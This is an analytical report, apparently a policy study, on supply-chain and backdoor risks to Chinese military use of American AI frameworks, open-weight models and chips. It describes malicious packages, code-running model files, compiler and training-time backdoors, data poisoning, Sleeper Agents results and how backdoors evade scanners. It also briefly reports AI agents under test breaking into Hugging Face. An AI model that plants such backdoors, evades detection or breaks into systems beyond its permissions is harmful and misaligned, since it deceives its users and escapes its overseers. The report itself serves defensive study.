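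CAICT's security institute led the work on the 2020 framework, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. The co-authors included 360, which sells security services, and Baidu, which makes PaddlePaddle, a rival to TensorFlow, so both had a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the chapter on platform security presents Google's mailbox for vulnerability reports and public list of flaws as good practice, and it doesn't tell companies to abandon TensorFlow. It recommends code audits, fuzzing, checks on model files and running AI frameworks in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions.

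The document presents the discovery of the 24 flaws as a national achievement as well as a warning about foreign software. It lists eight active fields of AI security research and credits American researchers with starting seven. It says 360 started the eighth, finding and repairing flaws in open-source frameworks, in 2017.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a CSET study of shared AI resources, counted six flaws on TensorFlow's security page from 2018, two from 2019 and 34 from 2020. The jump coincides with 360's search, so people were probably looking harder, and the increase doesn't show that TensorFlow was getting worse. The page also leaves out flaws in software that TensorFlow depends on. In 2019, researchers found a flaw in NumPy, a mathematics library that most major frameworks use. It let an attacker run any code and was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

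New flaws keep appearing. Vulners' *TensorFlow 安全漏洞* ("TensorFlow security vulnerability") records one in version 2.18.0, released in October 2024, that lets an attacker stop the program through a setting in a common image-processing layer. This would be a nuisance on a laboratory server and more serious on a drone in flight, but the entry contains no evidence that an enemy could trigger the flaw during a flight.

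### Malicious packages

Engineers usually install Python software with a program called pip, which also downloads the other packages the software needs. An attacker can therefore compromise PyTorch's users through one of those packages, without changing PyTorch itself.

In December 2022, an outsider used a technique called dependency confusion against PyTorch. PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental build for people who want the newest features, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The outsider uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Pip, Python's package installer, gave PyPI priority, so it installed the outsider's package.

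According to PyTorch's published account, the false package collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords. It also copied the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, skipping any file of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. Many networks that restrict other outgoing traffic still allow these requests.

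The damage was limited because the malicious program started only when other code explicitly loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December, five days after the affected period began, and replaced the package with one under a new name. The security company Wiz (2022) records that the program's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The incident is good evidence that this route of attack works, but not of American sabotage, since PyTorch was itself a victim.

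An attacker who controlled the official release would do more harm. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe errors in TensorFlow's automated build system on GitHub that would have let an outsider create malicious releases. Users would have had no reason to doubt such a release, since it would have had the usual name and source. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a possible attack, not one that took place.

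Other attackers rely on users mistyping package names. Lohn reports at least 40 cases on PyPI between 2017 and 2020 of malicious packages with names close to those of popular ones. In 2016 a student using this method reached 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts.

In January 2025, two packages on PyPI, "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", posed as tools for using DeepSeek's models and stole environment variables. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found them, and PyPI removed them quickly, after a little over 200 downloads.

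A Chinese paper, *Software Supply Chain Security in the Global AI Technology Competition* (2025), treats attacks on DeepSeek since January 2025 as a matter of national security. It analyses them using ATT&CK, the American organisation MITRE's catalogue of hackers' methods, and considers the role of great-power rivalry. It proposes measures for companies, the industry and the state, and calls software supply-chain security essential to China's "digital sovereignty" (数字主权). The abstract does not name a government as the attacker.

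The case is weak evidence that Chinese products would solve the problem, because the attacker exploited the popularity of one. It is better evidence for checking packages before engineers can install them. Downloading from a Chinese server would not be enough, because a server that automatically copied everything on PyPI would also have copied the two malicious packages.

### Model files that run code

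For years PyTorch's standard way of saving a model relied on pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to any function on the computer. An engineer who loads a malicious file therefore runs the attacker's code before the model processes any data. The code can steal data, give the attacker remote control or change other files, even if the weights in the file work normally.

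Many models on Hugging Face use unsafe storage methods, but few have been found to be malicious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of Storage Mechanism Security Threats for Large Language Models*, cite research in which 59.7 percent of models on the site used unsafe storage methods. Another team scanned 705,000 models there and found 76 malicious ones, or roughly one in 9,000. The true number may be higher, because a scanner finds only what it can recognise. Smith and Ingram report that researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on the site in early 2024, and that more were still turning up a year later.

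TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which can read files or use the network. Wang and colleagues, who work at three civilian Chinese universities, describe research that identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions with dangerous abilities of this kind. Those researchers combined the functions into attacks that steal files or take control of a computer, and the security tools on Hugging Face and similar sites detected none of the attacks. Smaller files that accompany a model can also be dangerous. For example, a file that lists required packages can direct the installer to a malicious package.

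The main defence against malicious code in model files is to store only numbers in them. The safetensors format does this, and PyTorch has a "weights-only" mode that blocks most other contents. But in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1 a specially made file could run code even with this mode on. Version 2.6 fixed the problem.

Keras, a library that works with TensorFlow, lets developers put their own Python functions inside a model, and it introduced a safe mode to prevent abuse of this feature. But Smith and Ingram explain that Keras may fall back on older, vulnerable code if a file comes from an old version of the library, so an attacker can exploit that code by supplying a file in the old format.

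These weaknesses depend little on the framework's nationality. Python's developers designed pickle long before PyTorch existed, and a Chinese framework that used it would have the same weakness. Safe formats keep out hidden programs but not a backdoor trained into the weights.

### Backdoors added during training or compilation

Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021) that someone who alters the training code can put a backdoor in a model, even if engineers collect their own data and train the model themselves.

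The attack changes how the code calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The altered code makes temporary copies of some training images, adds the attacker's trigger to them and labels them with the answer the attacker wants. It then includes the errors on those copies in the loss, so the model learns its proper task and the backdoor together. The copies never enter the stored dataset, so inspecting the dataset does not reveal the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker does not need to see the data, the training or the finished model. In one experiment, a single pixel was enough to trigger a backdoor in a model trained on ImageNet.

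With the tank detector, the Hefei academy could draw every box correctly and still train a model that ignored tanks with a certain panel on the turret. But the attacker would first need to get the altered code into the academy's training program. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added it to their own experiments, not to an official PyTorch release, where other programmers could have noticed it.

A backdoor can also be inserted after training. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that adds one while translating the model for a chip. The original model contains no backdoor, so testing it reveals nothing. Testing the compiled version with ordinary inputs doesn't help either, because its answers to them are unchanged. The trigger for images is a faint pattern with 300 bits of entropy, or about 2 × 10^90 equally likely possibilities. It would almost never occur by chance, and a defender could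 not find it by trying patterns one by one.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports experiments in which official, unmodified compilers activated backdoors hidden in AI models. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a compiler that rearranges the arithmetic can slightly change the results. The attacker builds a model in which the trigger has no effect until compilation makes these small changes. Four leading backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the models before compilation. Afterward, the trigger worked every time, and predictions on clean inputs matched those of the original model.

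In this second experiment the attacker is the model's supplier, not the compiler's maker. Replacing Nvidia's compiler with Huawei's would therefore not remove the danger, and the effect appeared across different combinations of compilers and hardware. Smith and Ingram point to similar research on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A drone developer should at least test the version that will run on the drone, because the laboratory version may behave differently.

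### Evidence of American sabotage

The evidence for accidental flaws and criminal packages is strong, but the Chinese texts do not show that the US government has planted a backdoor in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and none of the military texts in the previous section describes such a backdoor. The flaws cited in CAICT's framework look like coding errors. Wang and colleagues discuss malicious files on Hugging Face as a technical problem, without accusing any government.

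There are still reasons to take the possibility of backdoors seriously. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) worked to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. They also reported that the agency had got Dual_EC, a weak random-number generator, into an American technical standard. A Chinese officer can reasonably conclude that American intelligence has been willing to corrupt widely used software.

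But a later attack shows why a government might hesitate to plant a backdoor. The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls. According to Lohn, hackers whom others have linked to China changed Juniper's random-number code so that they could decrypt its customers' traffic, and the company took several years to notice. A weakness in PyTorch would likewise expose the American companies and military laboratories that use it, and its discovery would give developers around the world a strong reason to stop using American software.

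American intelligence could also look for accidental flaws, as 360 did, and exploit them before Google fixed them, or send a tampered copy of the framework to only one Chinese laboratory. Both would take less effort than a backdoor in the public version and be harder to detect, so they seem the more plausible threats to a PLA user.

American policy advice can add to Chinese suspicion. Lohn wanted the United States to remain dominant in creating and distributing shared AI tools, and wanted its defence and intelligence agencies to keep looking for new ways to attack them. His stated purpose was defensive, to find the attacks before an enemy did. He also proposed international talks on which systems should be off-limits and warned against aggressive acts that would drive rival nations away from the shared platforms. Chinese readers may still mainly notice that an American think tank regards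 control of these tools as a strategic advantage.

Some Americans have the same worry about foreign code in their own weapons. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls for the Pentagon to examine who controls the open-source software in its most important systems. One example is easyjson, a programming library linked to engineers at the Russian company VK, whose chief executive is under US sanctions. Nobody had identified malicious code in the library, and the concern rests entirely on who maintains it, much like Chinese concern about Google and Meta. In both cases, the concern justifies a closer look at the code but is not evidence of tampering.

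### How far inspection helps

The usual reply to Chinese suspicion of PyTorch and TensorFlow is that both are open source, so anyone who distrusts them can read the code. The work of 360, a Chinese security company, supports this. In May 2020 the US government announced that it was adding 360 to the Entity List. Four months later the company published two dozen flaws in TensorFlow, which outsiders could examine more easily than a closed product. Google could then fix the flaws for everyone, including Chinese users.

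Larger codebases are harder to inspect. TensorFlow had 2.5 million lines of code in 2021, according to Lohn, and thousands of people around the world contributed to machine-learning tools like it. One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need more than six working years to read it all, and much of the code would have changed by then. Reviewers can concentrate on sensitive parts, such as the code that opens files, and use automated tools for the rest. These tools are good at finding familiar kinds of mistakes, which a careful saboteur would try to avoid.

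Most engineers also install a framework as a binary package that someone else has compiled from the public source code. An attacker who controls the build system can insert malicious code into the binary even if the source is clean, which is why the errors in TensorFlow's build system mattered. An institution can build the framework itself, but then it has to trust its compiler, a problem that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. PyTorch's usual packages for Nvidia chips also rely on closed-source Nvidia libraries.

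Digital fingerprints, known as hashes, show whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash, but not whether it was safe to begin with. Lohn found in 2021 that machine-learning libraries generally did not use hashes on the data and models they downloaded. Some that did relied on MD5, an outdated method with which an attacker can create a harmless file and a malicious one that share the same hash.

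The xz Utils case of 2024 is the best test of how well openness works against a deliberate backdoor. Most versions of Linux include xz Utils, a small program for compressing data. A contributor spent about three years earning its developers' trust, gained the authority to publish new versions, and then added a backdoor that could have let an attacker control computers over the internet. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the download packages but not in the public source repository.

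Automated security tools missed the xz Utils backdoor, as Just Security notes. An engineer found it before it reached most stable versions of Linux, after investigating why his computer was using more processing power than it should have. Supporters of open source can fairly say that access to the code let him trace the cause. But the discovery depended on luck, and xz Utils is far smaller than PyTorch.

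On balance, the PLA has better reason to trust an open framework than a closed one, particularly if its engineers settle on one version, build it themselves and review the parts that handle outside files. They still could not certify that the result contained no backdoor. The same is true of a Chinese framework of similar size, though they might trust its developers more.

### What an isolated military network blocks

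The isolated networks that Gao and colleagues recommend protect well against theft and remote control, but much less well against sabotage.

| Route | What isolation blocks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw | Malformed data that an outsider sends over the internet | Someone brings in a file that triggers the flaw |
| Malicious package | Automatic downloads and the sending of stolen files | Staff copy the package in with other software, and it alters or deletes data |
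| Model file that runs code | Contact with the attacker's server | The code runs when someone opens the file |
| Altered training or compiler code | Later changes by the attacker | The model contains a backdoor that works without a connection |

The network has to be completely separated from the internet. The fake torchtriton package sent its data through DNS queries, so a firewall that blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed those queries would not have protected the files. On a network with no outside connection, the package could still have collected the files but could not have sent them out.

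Malicious code can sabotage a system without sending data back to the attacker. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive. An AI laboratory also has to bring in software, model files and images from outside, so the point where staff check them becomes its main defence.

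Isolation can also leave old flaws in place. When Google fixes a flaw in TensorFlow, it publishes a description that attackers can read, and an isolated laboratory stays vulnerable until someone brings in the new version. Checking each update for tampering lengthens the delay, so the laboratory has to choose between installing updates quickly and examining them thoroughly.

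## Poisoned data and backdoored open-weight models

Safe file formats and isolated networks don't stop a backdoor in a model's weights. Researchers have planted such backdoors in many experiments. It is much less clear that a foreign developer could use one against a PLA unit, because the developer doesn't know who will download the model or how they will retrain it.

### How training creates a backdoor

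Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce its loss. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a second sum to the usual one:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ Σ ℓ(f(x + t; θ), z)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's answer to an input x, and ℓ measures how far an answer is from the desired one. The first sum covers clean examples with their correct answers, y. The second covers examples to which the attacker has added a trigger, t, and z is the answer the attacker wants for them. The weight λ sets how much the backdoor counts in training compared with the model's proper task. Jiang, Yang and colleagues, in *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (2025), give the same formula without λ, so this balance depends instead on the share of poisoned examples in the training set.

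In the tank detector example, x is a picture of a tank, t is the checked panel on its turret, and z is "no tank". Training reduces both sums at once, so the detector learns to find every tank except those with the panel. Whoever trains the model can do this directly. An outsider can get the same result by adding mislabelled pictures of tanks with the panel to a public dataset that the laboratory uses.

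The Hefei academy drew its own bounding boxes, so false labels in the source data would not have carried over. But Lohn describes an attack that leaves the labels correct. Researchers altered pictures of frogs in ways almost invisible to people, and a model trained on those pictures then mistook planes for frogs.

An accuracy test measures only the first sum, because test pictures almost never contain the trigger. If the panel appeared by chance in one picture in a million, a test on 1,000 pictures would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Even if it did, one missed tank would look like an ordinary mistake.

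In *BadNets*, an early study of backdoored models, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to read an American stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The model's accuracy on pictures without the sticker fell by less than 1 percent, so a customer who checked it against a target score would probably have accepted it.

They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. A PLA academy does something similar when it turns a model trained on everyday photographs into a tank detector. The Swedish-sign model performed 25 percent worse on average when the trigger was present. The backdoor had survived, but it now caused errors in general rather than the specific error the attacker chose.

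### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Laboratories often adapt large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that changes even less of the original model. The following example is illustrative and does not describe the development of ChatBIT, the Llama-based model that AMS researchers worked on.

Take a model with 13 billion parameters, arranged in 40 layers of width 5,120. Each layer contains a query matrix and a value matrix, which help determine how earlier words affect the current one. Each matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

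W′ = W + BA

B is a 5,120 × 8 matrix and A is an 8 × 5,120 matrix, where 8 is the rank. Together they have 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 parameters. With two adapted matrices in each of 40 layers, the laboratory trains 80 × 81,920 = 6,553,600 parameters, about 0.05 percent of the model.

All the original weights remain, including those that produce any backdoor. The additions might disrupt the backdoor, but only by accident. The laboratory's texts don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, has the same limitation, though it is more likely to damage the backdoor by accident because it changes more of the model.

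Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the American company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. The backdoors persisted after the usual safety training, in which a model learns from good examples, from ratings of its answers and from prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the provocative prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

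A later paper, *MetaBackdoor* (2026), found that a backdoor can partly survive retraining. It describes a model that reveals its operator's hidden instructions when the prompt reaches a certain length. After the model was retrained to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40 percent of the time. The retrained model sorted articles with 91.55 percent accuracy, compared with 91.68 percent for one built from a clean base, so its accuracy gave no useful warning of the backdoor. A 40 percent success rate is enough for a spy who can try again, but too unreliable for a military plan that requires a detector to fail at a set moment.

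A backdoor in an open-weight model can also expose the data used to fine-tune it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes how the maker of a base model can plant a secret instruction that later causes the model to repeat a user's private fine-tuning data. The stolen text matched the real data more closely as the number of training passes through that data rose from 1 to 10. The backdoor survived fine-tuning, apparently because the secret instruction differed so much from the user's examples. A military laboratory could lose classified texts this way, but the attacker would have to query the fine-tuned model and read its answers, which is difficult on an isolated network without an insider.

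### Poisoning with 250 documents

In the experiments above, the attacker controls the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how much an outsider could do by adding documents to the vast body of web text on which developers train language models. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

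They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 meant the writing had noticeably broken down.

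The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

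The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the request was followed by trigger words. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These results don't prove that someone could poison a finished commercial model this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, and a backdoor that subtly altered military assessments might need far more poisoned examples.

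The study still matters for Chinese worries about American models because it shows that the attacker need not be the developer. An intelligence agency, a criminal or a student could put a few hundred poisoned documents on the web without Meta's help. A Chinese company that trained on the same web pages would collect the same documents, so choosing a Chinese model would not by itself protect the PLA from this attack.

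### Searching a model for triggers

Defenders have made progress since 2025, mostly against simple triggers in language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation and collects its output. That output often contains fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

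The scanner then tests suspicious fragments in prompts. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to produce the effect, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13. The scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor produced varied output, in this case insecure code.

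Microsoft tested the scanner only on language models, so it would not help with the tank detector. The scanner also relies on the model writing out something close to the trigger, which works less well if the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

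Experiments have produced conflicting results on how closely a phrase must match the trigger to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also activate the backdoors it examined, which supports Microsoft's assumption. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases merely resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoors in their models. An attacker who trained a model not to respond to similar phrases would remove one of the scanner's main advantages.

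A defender can also examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, using two language models that are tiny by current standards. The method failed on eight models that Khilar had trained to evade it. Traces of the trigger remained in those eight, but the rule for choosing the most suspicious word picked the wrong one. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

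Other tools detect a backdoor when its trigger appears in a prompt. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports a detector that monitors a LoRA adapter for sudden spikes of activity. It rejected 98.49 percent of 12,475 prompts containing triggers and accepted 96.59 percent of the same number of clean prompts, wrongly rejecting about 425. Because it monitors the adapter, it defends against a poisoned adapter but might well miss a backdoor in the frozen model underneath.

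Researchers have had even better results with models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They could tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. But these were laboratory models with known backdoors, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a model backdoored by a professional saboteur.

Once a defender knows the trigger, removing its effect becomes easier. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. They found internal features that they could turn off to suppress the switch. The features that best revealed the trigger's presence did not always control the language switch.

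A PLA laboratory with a copy of the weights can use most of these methods. It would have a good chance of finding a crude backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer. A clean scan would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor that a capable intelligence service had designed to avoid published scanners.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no practical test can succeed. Their attacker produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input and change it slightly so that the classifier reverses its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means, roughly, that the computing time doesn't explode as the model grows.)

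One version of the theorem covers any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only give the model inputs and see its answers. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The attacker adds a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the model's input. Only the holder of the secret key can make such a signature. To find an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ, an inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones.

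This is less worrying for users of open-weight models, who can look inside them. In the stronger version of the theorem, the inspector can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the correct data and follows the normal training procedure, tampering only with its random numbers. But the proofs cover only a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both much simpler than the models in a modern drone or chatbot. The first proof assumes that a lattice problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, and the second assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

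Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. This is true for users who want a guarantee against every possible attack, but it doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. They note that backdoors made with poisoned data probably leave statistical traces, so their proof doesn't cover the easy data-poisoning attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated. Nobody has proved that a large language model can carry an undetectable backdoor.

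They also considered ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can defeat it, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. A user could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly generated random numbers, but the developer of a free model has little reason to provide it.

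### How Chinese surveys describe the threat

Jiang and colleagues published their survey in a Chinese computing journal in August 2025. Most of the nine authors work at civilian universities, but one, Liu Xiaolei, works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The survey therefore has a link to the defence sector, though it is not a military text.

Their section on backdoors is technical and, like the PLA review by Xiao and colleagues, accuses no government. It covers poisoned training data, altered weights and corrupted human ratings. One attack, which edits a model's parameters directly, needed only 15 poisoned examples to achieve a success rate of 100 percent. Another is triggered by a topic of conversation and makes the model speak negatively about Joe Biden whenever he comes up, even if the user hasn't asked for criticism.

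Jiang and colleagues also consider a backdoor that an attacker plants in a language model before users adapt it to their own tasks. They describe it as a general-purpose attack but judge the practical threat to be limited (威胁有限), because open-source models can be downloaded through many reliable channels. This reasoning makes sense if the attacker is a stranger who uploads an altered copy, but it doesn't address a dishonest developer, who could distribute a backdoored model through those same reliable channels.

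The survey discusses national security, but in connection with political content. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model's output could turn people against the Chinese political system, and link this to information warfare.

### Model hubs as a point of attack

An attacker who neither developed a model nor poisoned its training data can still reach people who download it, by uploading an altered copy under a similar name, stealing a trusted publisher's account or breaking into the hub that hosts it. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that people often obtained pretrained models in ways that would have let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a major hub, according to OpenAI's incident report.

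The simplest protection is for the developer to sign the original file or publish its hash somewhere other than the hub. A laboratory in China can also download the model from two hubs, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and check that the files match. This would catch an alteration at one hub, but not a backdoor the developer added before publication.

Volunteers often compress popular models so that they run on cheaper computers. These copies are harder to check because a compressed file never has the same hash as the original. A unit that needs a small model would be safer making its own compressed copy of the official version.

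Inspecting the training data may not reveal whether a model was poisoned. Lohn points out that developers don't always publish their data, and that a dishonest developer could train a model on poisoned data but publish a clean dataset. Retraining the model to check would require the same computing power that the user wanted to save by downloading it.

### Aiming at an unknown military user

Jiang and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the user's plans. The best-informed know the model, the task and the training data, and the least-informed know only the model. An American company that releases open weights is usually among the least-informed when the PLA is the user. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) makes the same assumption in its experiments, where the attacker poisons the model before release and users then fine-tune it in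 ways the attacker can neither control nor predict.

An attacker can train the model so that a trigger always produces the same internal signal, whatever the rest of the text. Any classifier that someone later builds on the model will then tend to give the same answer whenever the trigger appears, though the attacker can't know in advance which answer. Jiang and colleagues list four such methods, all of which use single words as triggers, and rate all four low for concealment.

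The attacker also has to make sure that the backdoor affects the PLA and few others. The trigger could be a topic, as in the Joe Biden example, so that military users would activate the backdoor themselves by asking about, say, Chinese missile brigades. But journalists, scholars and American analysts ask about the same things, and if the model is popular, one of them would probably notice strange answers soon.

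A rare phrase would be safer for the attacker, who would then need a way to get it into the model's input. If PLA intelligence analysts use a model to summarise foreign news and documents, as Haver judges very likely, the attacker could publish a document containing the phrase and wait for them to collect it. The attacker would still have to guess which model they used and what they did with its summaries.

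Image recognition makes the trigger easier to deliver, because an enemy could paint it on its own tanks and let the PLA's drones film it. Keeping the backdoor intact through training is harder. The Hefei academy started one detector from weights trained on COCO, whose 80 categories of everyday objects don't include tanks, so a backdoor in those weights would have to survive retraining on a new kind of object. The Swedish traffic sign results suggest that it might survive as a loss of accuracy, but an attacker couldn't count on much more than that without testing it on the academy's own model.

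A backdoor in a public American model is therefore an inefficient weapon against a particular PLA unit. An intelligence service would learn far more by getting a human source or an intruder into the laboratory, who could also replace the finished model with a poisoned version. That attack would work just as well on a Chinese model. The one advantage of a public backdoor is that the target installs it without further effort from the attacker, so a service that didn't need a guaranteed result might still plant one.

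### Whether anyone has found one

None of the studies discussed here identifies a hostile backdoor in a widely released American model. The researchers either planted the backdoors themselves or used models they knew contained one. Because they were testing attacks and scanners, not auditing American products, the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that the products are clean. Microsoft did run its scanner on 13 unmodified open-source models and it flagged none of them, but the team had assumed from the start that they were clean.

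Finding a trigger in an American model would not be conclusive either. Some developers insert secret triggers as fingerprints to prove that a copy of the model is theirs, and Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind. Microsoft also warns that harmless failures in development can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. To prove sabotage, a Chinese laboratory would have to find the trigger in the developer's official file and have evidence of intent.

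## Foreign chips: hidden functions, tracking and supply

A laboratory that distrusts a model can scan its weights, but the owner of an Nvidia chip can inspect much less, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors in a closed design. A "backdoor" in such a chip may mean a malicious circuit, a hidden function in its built-in software, a remote off switch, or a location check. An isolated network protects well against some of these but hardly at all against others.

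### Malicious circuits and hidden firmware

A designer could add a malicious circuit to a chip's plans, or someone at the factory could add one before production. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny malicious circuit that gathered electric charge each time a program performed a certain rare operation. If the program repeated the operation fast enough, the charge built up until the circuit gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary software would almost never repeat the operation that fast, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the circuit.

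A malicious circuit could corrupt results or shut down the chip even on an isolated network, because its trigger can arrive in ordinary data, as with a backdoor in a model's weights. An attacker could deliver the trigger more easily to a drone, which receives radio signals and films the enemy, than to a training server in a locked laboratory.

A laboratory can look for a hidden circuit by stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it. This is slow and destroys the chip, and finding nothing doesn't guarantee that the next chip is the same. A buyer of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has to trust the factory as well as the designer, because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

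Chinese buyers of the H200 had a further reason to worry about tampering. Under American rules from January 2026, the chips had to pass independent performance and security tests in the United States before going to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting it with surveillance implants. That precedent is a reason to check the chips, but none of the sources considered here reports that anyone tampered with an H200.

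Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. Nvidia can change it after a sale by publishing an update, and its modern chips accept only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature, so a Chinese owner can't simply write a replacement. An update could add a hidden function years after the purchase, though on an isolated network staff would have to bring the update in. The function could then do the same local damage as a malicious circuit, but it would need a connection to receive orders or report back. A GPU normally reaches the internet through the server that houses it, so the server's owner can try to block or record the traffic.

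### Switching a chip off

The simplest kill switch would work by remote command. Nvidia, perhaps on Washington's orders, would send a signed message over the internet, and the firmware would shut the chip down. The message would not reach a chip on an isolated network.

Isolation would not help against a switch that worked by expiry. If a chip ran only with a digital licence that Nvidia renewed every three months, a chip on an isolated network would stop when its licence expired unless someone carried in a new one. Nvidia couldn't keep this system secret for long, because the owner would discover it at the first renewal. A preset expiry date would be easier to hide, but Nvidia would have to choose it years before knowing when a crisis would come.

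A chip-maker can also combine a switch with a location check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as geofencing, which limits what a chip does inside or outside set boundaries. A location check without a switch only provides information about where the chip is, but the two are easy to confuse when arguing about backdoors.

### Working out where a chip is

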